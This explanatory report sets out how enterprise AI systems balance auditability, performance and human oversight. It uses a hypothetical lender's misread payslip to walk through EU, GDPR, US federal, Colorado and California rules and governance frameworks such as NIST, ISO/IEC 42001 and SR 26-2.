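# Trade-offs between auditability, performance and human oversight in enterprise AI systems

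## What do auditability, performance and human oversight mean for a business AI system?

An enterprise AI system is software, built around a machine-learning model, that a company uses in its own operations, for example to decide on loans, settle insurance claims, check contracts, screen transactions or answer customers. Companies generally want performance, auditability and human oversight from such a system. Performance means that the system does the work well and at low cost. Auditability means that it leaves evidence from which someone can later establish what happened. Human oversight means that people can catch and correct its mistakes. Regulators and customers want some of these things too, though their priorities sometimes differ.

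### What the system consists of

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a method for judging whether a company should put a generative AI workflow into use, breaks a system into six components: the model and its settings; the prompts and policies; the retrieval of documents and other context; the tools and permissions; the guardrails and logging; and the human roles, checkpoints and rules for escalating a case from the machine to a person. Because people are part of the system, a bank that runs the same model in two departments, with a compulsory second reader in only one, has two different systems and has to test both. A change to any component, such as a new model version, calls for a fresh test.

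Two organisations usually share responsibility for auditability, performance and human oversight. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The provider therefore tends to hold the evidence about how the model was built, while the deployer holds the evidence about how it affected a particular customer.

Business AI systems fall into three broad kinds. A scoring model takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A language model writes text or extracts facts from it, and typically fails by producing fluent but incorrect statements. An agent carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as databases, email or payment systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a step, the surrounding software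 (the "harness") carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The harness also holds the agent's memory, its credentials and any approval gates. An agent's authority to act is therefore separate from its model's ability, and even a weak model can have access to the payment system.

### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

Suppose a consumer lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and uses all three kinds. A language model extracts income and outgoings from payslips and bank statements. A scoring model combines those figures with the applicant's credit history to estimate the probability of default. Fixed rules then approve the low-risk applications, refuse the high-risk ones and send the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk. An agent writes to applicants for missing documents and sends them the decisions. If a person instead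 spent six minutes on every application, the work would take 1,000 hours a month and require six to seven full-time staff.

For example, one applicant's payslip shows a monthly income of 4,200, but the language model extracts 2,400. The scoring model calculates correctly from the wrong figure, and the rules reject the application. Nobody at the lender notices the error, and three months later the applicant complains.

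To reconstruct the case, an auditor investigating the complaint needs the original payslip, the figure extracted from it, the versions of both models, the cut-off in force that day, and a record of whether any employee opened the file. The auditor will also want to know how many other payslips were handled the same way.

The manager of the lending business looks at monthly figures for defaults, cost per decision, waiting times and the share of files that needed staff. A single misread payslip matters to the manager mostly as a sign of how often such errors happen, and the practical question is how much it would have cost to catch it.

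The applicant needs the true reason for the refusal, a way to correct the figure, and someone with the authority to reverse the decision. A model version number is of little use to them. Zhu and Cai place people in this position outside the boundary of the AI system, since they neither operate it nor gave it its task, and argue that these people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. A lender could satisfy its auditor and its manager without providing any such channels.

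### Auditability

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish later what it did, whether it followed the rules, and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing, two terms that people often use in its place. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility if it did not. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened from the evidence and checking it against the rules. Neither can succeed unless the system is auditable.

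Nian and colleagues give the example of an office agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. If the log shows only that an email was sent, an auditor can begin an investigation but cannot complete it. Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, because the lender could keep a perfect record of the misread payslip and still have no one whose job is to answer for the error.

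*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to mean a system's capacity to be independently assessed against legal, ethical and technical standards throughout its life. This includes its training data and development documents as well as the record of its daily operation. The broader sense matters when a complaint concerns a pattern. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica audited it and found bias against defendants of colour, which no single defendant's file would have shown. The paper also distinguishes internal audits by a company's own team, which outsiders tend to distrust, from external audits by independent parties. An external audit after launch may come too late to prevent some of the harm it finds.

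Explainability is something else again. It concerns whether a person can understand how a system reached its output, and there are several routes to it:

- An interpretable model, such as a points-based score or a short set of rules, has a calculation that a person can follow directly.
- A post-hoc explanation is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.
- A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer.

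In the payslip case, an explanation of the score would name low income as the main reason for refusal. That would describe the calculation correctly but mislead everyone who read it. A reviewer could find the mistake only if the original payslip were stored with the extracted figure. Conversely, a lender might use a very simple formula but be unable to check any past decision because it kept none of the inputs.

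Engineers use everyday software monitoring to see whether a service is running, how fast it responds and where it crashes, but this is not enough for an audit either. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still omit who approved an action, what class of data it touched, or whether anyone has since altered the log. They set five conditions for a usable record, including recoverable actions and protection against tampering. An auditor may also want to rerun a past case, which is easiest under deterministic inference, where the same input always gives the same output.

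### Performance

Performance is how well a system does its job. It has at least four parts: accuracy, cost per case, speed, and coverage, which is the share of cases the system can handle without a person.

Accuracy is less simple than it sounds because the lender can be wrong in two ways. It can approve someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid. The first error shows up in the accounts, but the second usually goes unseen because a refused applicant cannot show that they would have repaid the loan.

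The choice of measure matters even more for generated text. Ali and colleagues report a pilot at a global bank in which two older language models, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, drafted sections of credit memos. They counted any assertion that the permitted sources did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true, because the work requires traceability. Their measure of accuracy therefore included some auditability. The hallucination rate was 1.6% of sentences for Gemini and 3.2% for Llama. In a check of the drafts against the bank's credit policy, the Llama system picked up 95% of the required items and the Gemini system 80%. Llama scored higher overall when all the measures had equal weight, and Gemini did when faithfulness to the sources had more weight. The bank recorded neither sample sizes nor margins of error, so the pilot is poor evidence about which model is better, but it is good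 evidence that the answer depends on how someone chooses to weight the measures.

A system also has to stay accurate over repeated runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) cites a test in which agents built on GPT-4, now a very old model, succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% when they had to succeed on eight runs in a row. Such tests are part of validation, in which people independent of the developers check whether a model works for its intended use and where it fails.

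Failed attempts cost money too, so Mehta divides total cost by the number of successful tasks. In his comparison of six agents on 300 business tasks, the most accurate completed 74.1% at $5.12 a task, or about $6.91 per success. A cheaper one completed 68.7% at $0.31 a task, or about $0.45 per success. Whether the extra five points of accuracy are worth 15 times the price depends on what a failure costs, which will be very different for a loan and a meeting summary. Staff time is also a cost. Ali and colleagues calculate time saved by subtracting both generation and review time from the time a task took by hand. A memo that took 30 minutes by hand, and now takes one minute to generate and 14 to check, takes half as long.

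For the applicant, speed is the time from application to answer, including any days the file waits for an underwriter. Coverage, the share of applications decided automatically, is easy to overlook, but it affects how the other figures should be read. The lender can make its automatic decisions more accurate by sending more of the doubtful files to staff. A 1% error rate is therefore harder to achieve when the system decides 9,500 of the applications than when it decides 6,000.

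### Human oversight

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor, approve, correct, override or stop an AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, asks in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) for at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight meaningful if that involvement improves decisions rather than being a formality. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that a company must deliberately assign the oversight role to someone and train them for it.

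Human oversight is usually described as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training. Because of these different origins, the phrase can mean very different things. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise writers for using it to make systems sound safe without examining what the person does.

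Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test: would the system still produce an outcome if the person did nothing?

A person is **in the loop** if each case must wait for them to act. The lender's underwriter is in the loop for every file the rules refer to them. The term does not imply careful review, since a compulsory signature counts even if it has become routine.

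A person is **on the loop** if the system would proceed without them but they can step in before the outcome takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this role to a switch. At the lender, an employee might watch automatic approvals and stop a suspicious one before the money leaves. The role is the same however long the person has to step in, so someone who can pull cases out while the lender holds its decisions overnight is also on the loop.

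Other people **review overall results**. A credit committee that meets monthly to look at default rates, complaints and refusals across groups of applicants can move the cut-off or suspend the model. Its review comes too late for the applicant with the misread payslip, unless the lender reopens the case, but it may protect later applicants from similar errors. Baum and Laux treat this as a delayed form of standing on the loop. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, uses "human in command" for a similar role, where people set a system's purpose and limits and audit its results.

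One employee can hold several of these positions at once, as a gate for referred files and a switch for automatic ones. Baum and Laux would reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective roles, because they think helping to make a decision is not the same as overseeing it. This is a fair point, but businesses use the word more broadly and count the approving underwriter as an overseer too.

None of the positions guarantees that the person will notice an error, not least because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Ali and colleagues therefore propose testing the reviewer as well as the model, by planting known errors in the files and calculating the share the reviewer finds.

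### Means of control and possible conflicts

Companies pursue auditability, performance and human oversight mainly in four ways. They can choose a domain-specific model, trained, tuned or built into a product for one field or task, over a general-purpose model, which is made for many tasks and usually reached through a vendor's interface. They can adopt a governance framework, a set of rules about who may approve, test, change and stop a system. They can keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, model versions, outputs, actions and human approvals. They can also use human review, in which a person examines cases and can correct or reject the result.

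Each of these costs something, and the aims may pull against one another in three places.

- **Auditability and performance:** must the lender accept a less accurate, slower or dearer system to get decisions that it can trace and explain?
- **Oversight and performance:** does an underwriter who checks the machine's work remove more errors than they introduce, and enough of them to justify the wait and the wages?
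- **Auditability and oversight:** do fuller records and explanations help the underwriter to spot the misread payslip, or do they make the wrong figure easier to believe?

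## What does the law require companies to record, explain and supervise?

No single law covers every business AI system, so a company's duties depend on where its customers live and what it uses the system for. Nearly all of the strictest rules apply to consumer lending, but they usually don't apply to software that checks supplier contracts or sorts customer emails. Regulators also issue guidance, such as the US banking letter SR 26-2 on model risk, which influences what banks do but does not bind them as a statute would.

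### The EU AI Act: which systems, and from when

Most duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, pricing life and health insurance, and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited late technical standards and missing national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only a handful of member states, including Ireland and Italy, as having notified the Commission of their contact point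 for supervision.

The Act also exempts systems that were on the market or in service before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes this to mean a substantial modification. A lender that starts using a scoring model in early 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore never have to meet these duties for that model, which gives it a reason to keep the model running after a better one becomes available. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

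Most of the duties fall on the provider. A lender that buys its scoring model is only a deployer, but one that builds its own or turns a general-purpose AI system into a credit assessor is both provider and deployer. When a lender converts a general-purpose system in this way, the 2026 amendments require the original vendor to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will probably add this condition to their terms.

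The language model that misread the payslip is less clearly high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system used in an Annex III field is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. The Act's recitals give converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. A company selling the payslip reader as a separate product could argue that the product does exactly this, but it would have to document its assessment and register the product. If the payslip reader is part of the credit-scoring system, the same duties cover both. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026.

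### Logs, overseers and accuracy under the Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that record events automatically throughout their life. The log must help people identify when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Only for remote biometric identification does the Act list specific fields, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log that held the time, the model version and the score, but not the payslip.

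**Retention.** Article 19 requires providers and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the records required by financial services law. The lender's applicant complained after three months, well within the minimum. An applicant who complained after eight months would depend on the lender having chosen to keep the logs longer, which may conflict with the data protection rule against keeping more personal data than necessary.

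**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
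- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who can flag a suspicious refusal but not reverse it would not have enough authority.

Neither article requires a person to approve each loan decision. The lender could let the system refuse applicants automatically while a qualified employee supervised on the loop, with the power to pull cases out. A general lack of AI knowledge among staff does not necessarily break the law either. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 4 has required companies only to support their employees' AI literacy, not to guarantee any particular level of it.

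Article 26 also requires the lender to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell applicants that it is in use. If the lender has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty comes closest to covering the payslip error, although a wrong figure can still be relevant. The fine for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

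A lender that scores consumers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The assessment must set out who might be harmed, how human oversight will work, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Under the 2026 amendments, the lender can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

**Accuracy.** Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. These figures come from the provider's own tests, so a lender with unusual customers would still need to run its own.

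**Explanation.** Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if an underwriter made the final choice.

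It is not entirely clear when this right begins. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. On that reading, applicants have had the right since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies credit scoring as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems could also prevent applicants from relying on the right. A lender that refused an explanation today could therefore argue that the AI Act did not yet require one, but this would gain it little because data protection law already gives applicants a similar right.

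### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here means the lender. Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

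There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. In practice, the lender needs staff to handle appeals, but no employee has to see the file before the first refusal.

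Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made these duties stricter. The first, of 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA declined to disclose the details of its calculation. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would not have the information to give one.

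Adding an employee at the end of the process therefore does not reliably avoid Article 22. If an underwriter nearly always follows a bureau's score, the bureau may legally count as the decision-maker. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

The second ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it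 to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

This may be the most useful of the European rules for the lender's applicant. They earn 4,200, so a letter giving low income as the reason would puzzle them. But if the letter said that the lender would have approved an income of, say, 3,000 instead of 2,400, they would see that the lender had the wrong figure and could have it corrected under Article 16 of the GDPR.

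The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act amendments. These changes were still under negotiation when White & Case described the package.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled US applicants to the reasons they were refused credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a creditor 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. After a refusal, the creditor must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The creditor may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The reasons must be the ones that drove the decision, and there is no exception for models that are hard to interpret.

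A lender that cannot tell which factors lowered an applicant's score cannot safely use the score to refuse them credit. The lender can use a model that isn't interpretable, but if a post-hoc explanation method identifies the wrong factor, the notice to the applicant will be false.

Regulation B would nonetheless do little to reveal the payslip error. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a standard reason on the regulation's sample form, and the lender would not have to state the income it had used. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to get a free copy and dispute its contents, but the report would not contain the error, which arose inside the lender's own system.

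Regulation B's record-keeping rule is more helpful. It requires a creditor to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. This preserves the evidence in a single case more directly than Article 12 of the AI Act does, even though the US rule long predates the use of language models to read payslips.

### Colorado and California

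Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

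The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay that date. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, insurance, jobs, housing, education, health care or public services. Tools that only summarise information for a person to read are exempt. The lender would struggle to use that exemption because the payslip reader fed a figure into an automatic refusal.

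The developer must document the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of training data, and notify deployers of material updates. The deployer, in this case the lender, must:

- notify consumers before using the system, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
- give anyone who suffers an adverse outcome a plain-language account of the decision and the system's role within 30 days;
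- on request, tell them how to correct inaccurate personal data;
- on request, offer meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records that show its compliance for at least three years after the decision.

The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must understand the main factors behind the output, must not default to that output, and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. For the lender's applicant, this means the reviewer has to look at the payslip, because checking only that the score followed from an income of 2,400 would not meet the definition. The applicant can have the income figure corrected but not the score, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores.

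A creditor can use the same refusal notice for federal and Colorado law if it meets the requirements of both. A notice that gives only "insufficient income" as the reason would not meet Colorado's, because it leaves out the system's role in the decision.

Colorado's AI law leaves large gaps in protection. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the exemptions for industries likely to use the systems it covers. For example, insurers that comply with the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms count as complying with the AI law in their insurance business. Only the attorney general can enforce the AI law, and a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first.

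Colorado's attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft on 11 August, would require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* notes that generic references to "internal policies" would not be enough, as is largely the case under Regulation B.

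A revised draft of 6 October kept the January start date and included a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after the final rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw is right that such a promise does not bind the attorney general later, though the Chamber has an interest in delay.

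California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If an underwriter met these conditions, the lender's referred files would fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's.

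Covered businesses in California must explain how the system works before using it and, on request, disclose how it processed a person's data and what it produced. With some exceptions, they must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Most of this may not apply to consumer lenders, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy. Consumer Finance Monitor expects Colorado's law to have a wider influence on AI policy because it covers various kinds of data that California exempts (*Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations*, 2026).

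### What the law leaves open

None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. If the lender planted ten misread payslips in an underwriter's files and the underwriter found two, the underwriter might still have the training, authority and information that Article 26 requires. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output comes closer to a test of reviewers' behaviour, but it doesn't specify how often they should disagree with the system.

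The law sometimes gives a company a reason to add a human reviewer without checking whether that person improves decisions. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules, the strictest duties may not apply to a decision if a human is genuinely involved in it. An employee who approves everything without review should not meet the conditions for that involvement, but a conscientious underwriter would meet them even if they made the results worse.

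The required depth of explanation is also unsettled. A US creditor must give the principal reasons for its decision, a European controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a deployer under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A points-based score could satisfy all three requirements, as could a far more complex model with a reliable post-hoc explanation. No statute sets a test for whether a post-hoc explanation accurately reflects the model.

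The law also has no rule for resolving a conflict between accuracy and intelligibility. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, and neither article takes priority. If a readable model refused 300 good borrowers a month and an opaque one refused 250, the lender could probably defend using either, provided it could still give each applicant true reasons. Harmonised technical standards may eventually narrow that choice, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. However, the EU postponed the duties partly because those standards were late.

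## How do governance frameworks turn these duties into daily work?

A law can require appropriate accuracy and competent overseers, but someone at the lender still has to decide how many payslips to test before launch and who may switch the system off on a weekend. A company that adopts a governance framework settles such questions in advance. It assigns specific jobs to named people and holds a system back at set points until those jobs are done.

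### The lender's system, from inventory to incident

The work usually begins with an inventory of every system in use or under development. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for US bank examiners, lists details that a bank may document. They include the system's intended and excluded uses, the data it can reach, the actions it can take, and the circumstances in which a person must review or suspend it. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, and it covers ordinary systems too.)

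The owner of each system, normally the manager whose business depends on it, writes its entry. Separate entries for the payslip reader, the scoring model, the approval rules and the agent would be more useful than a single entry for the lender's "credit engine". They should show that the scoring model uses the payslip reader's output. The list should also include tools that nobody approved, such as a personal chatbot account into which an underwriter pastes payslips.

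A risk team then puts each system in a risk tier, which determines how much testing and supervision it gets. The owner shouldn't choose the tier, because a lower tier means a faster launch. A hurried team might put the payslip reader in the lowest tier because it looks clerical, but its mistakes can lead straight to an automatic refusal. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure and the authority they hold, not by their technical sophistication. In guidance for its examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. By that test, the payslip reader belongs in the same tier as the score.

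Next, people who did not build the system validate it. For the payslip reader, they could test it on payslips whose correct figures they already know and count the mistakes. A small test can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the reader gets one income in 200 wrong, which means 50 wrong incomes a month at 10,000 applications. A random sample of 200 payslips has a 37% chance (0.995 to the power of 200) of containing no errors. A sample of 600 cuts that chance to 5%. At two minutes a payslip, the larger test takes 20 hours.

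The validators report their findings, but a senior manager or committee usually decides whether to approve the system for launch, refuse it or attach conditions. For example, they might require an underwriter to review any file where the payslip income differs by more than 10% from the income the applicant declared. The applicant who earned 4,200 would presumably have declared it, so this rule would have caught the error. A later auditor can also see from the sign-off who accepted the remaining risks.

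After launch, the owner's staff monitor the system against limits set at sign-off. A lender can track its default rate, but that leaves out applicants it wrongly refused. To find those errors, it would have to keep sampling payslips or track how many refused applicants win an appeal. Morrison Foerster's summary covers monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

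Under change control, nobody may install a new model version, edit a prompt or move the cut-off until the risk team has decided whether the change needs to be validated again. This is fairly easy for software that the lender runs itself, but impossible if a vendor updates its model without notice. The lender therefore needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version until validators have rerun the 600 payslips.

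Some errors will still get through, and the framework should specify what happens then. When the applicant complains, the complaints team has to correct the file and consider whether the system is at fault. A manager named beforehand decides whether to suspend automatic refusals, and staff look for other people affected. Three months of applications is 30,000 files, and rereading every payslip by hand would take 1,000 hours. If the lender refused a fifth of the applications, rereading only the refusals would take 200 hours. The validators can then add the misread payslips to their tests.

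Internal auditors check whether everyone else did these jobs properly, generally without repeating the validation. A company with 20 employees cannot give each job to a different person, but it can hire an outside validator, or at least have someone other than the model's builder also test it.

### Voluntary frameworks and who checks them

A company can design these steps itself or adopt them from an existing framework. The three best-known frameworks differ more in whether anyone outside the company reviews the work than in the work they describe.

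The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose and the people it may affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about what to do with the results. NIST does not inspect companies or issue certificates, so a customer would struggle to tell whether the lender had adopted the framework thoroughly or just mentioned it on its website.

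ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI. Its requirements include risk assessments, assessments of the effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management. A company can pay an independent certification body to check that it meets the requirements, so customers don't have to rely only on the company's word. The auditors normally return each year. But the certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any one model. A certified lender could follow its procedures and still misread one payslip in 200, if those procedures allowed a test of only 200 payslips.

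Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, and no inspector checks it. The authority asks companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before launch, set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and give its users the information and training they need. The limit on access is probably the most useful of these measures for the lender, because an agent that writes to applicants for missing documents doesn't need permission to change their income figures.

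*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that the NIST and ISO documents set objectives but do not prescribe how to control an agent while it is running. It proposes giving an agent more autonomy in four stages. The agent first makes recommendations, then shares the work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally acts more freely within rules that a company can audit. It advances only after proving reliable. The paper illustrates this scheme with a customer-service email agent but does not test whether the scheme prevents mistakes.

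Software companies are trying to build such controls into their products. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a Microsoft design with four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. At the lender, a policy might forbid the agent to send a refusal before the income check is complete. A control would block the email, monitoring would show the attempt, and a stored record would let an auditor confirm the block later. The design is attractive because it does not depend on staff remembering the policy, though the description comes from a vendor with products to sell.

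### US bank guidance: SR 11-7 and SR 26-2

Large US banks have worked with a framework of this kind since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing model risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance with SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

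Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions in detail. The main differences are:

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change |
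| Independence of validators | Detailed passages on reporting lines, pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Board and senior management | Detailed duties and an annual policy review | General principles, such as clear roles and accountability |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties the effort a bank puts into a model to the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, for example the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the model is for, and managing financial risk counts as an important purpose. The bank considers materiality alongside inherent risk, which rises with complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions. It may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model. The lender's score decides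 most of its loans, so it would need rigorous model risk management.

**Effective challenge** is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Suppose a validator finds that the score works badly for self-employed applicants and writes a memo, but the launch goes ahead unaltered. This counts as effective challenge only if someone with authority weighed the finding and had good reason to reject it. Orrick regards the reduced emphasis on validators' independence as a notable shift. The shift gives a small team more freedom, but it also makes it easier for a bank to let validators report to the manager whose model they are testing.

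**Models without a checkable theory.** Validators traditionally examine a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. This is hard for a machine-learning model with thousands of interacting parts. SR 26-2 accepts that other assessments may be more practical, such as interpretability measures or comparison with other models. The lender could run a simple points-based score on the same past applications and investigate the cases where the results differ most. This would show where the complex model gives odd results, but it would miss bad inputs that both models share, such as the income of 2,400, which would have led to a refusal under either model.

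A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete.

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see its code or training data, but SR 26-2 still recommends that someone validate the model and that the bank keep comparing its output with real results.

The agencies say that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act if poor model management results in a violation of law or in unsafe or unsound practices.

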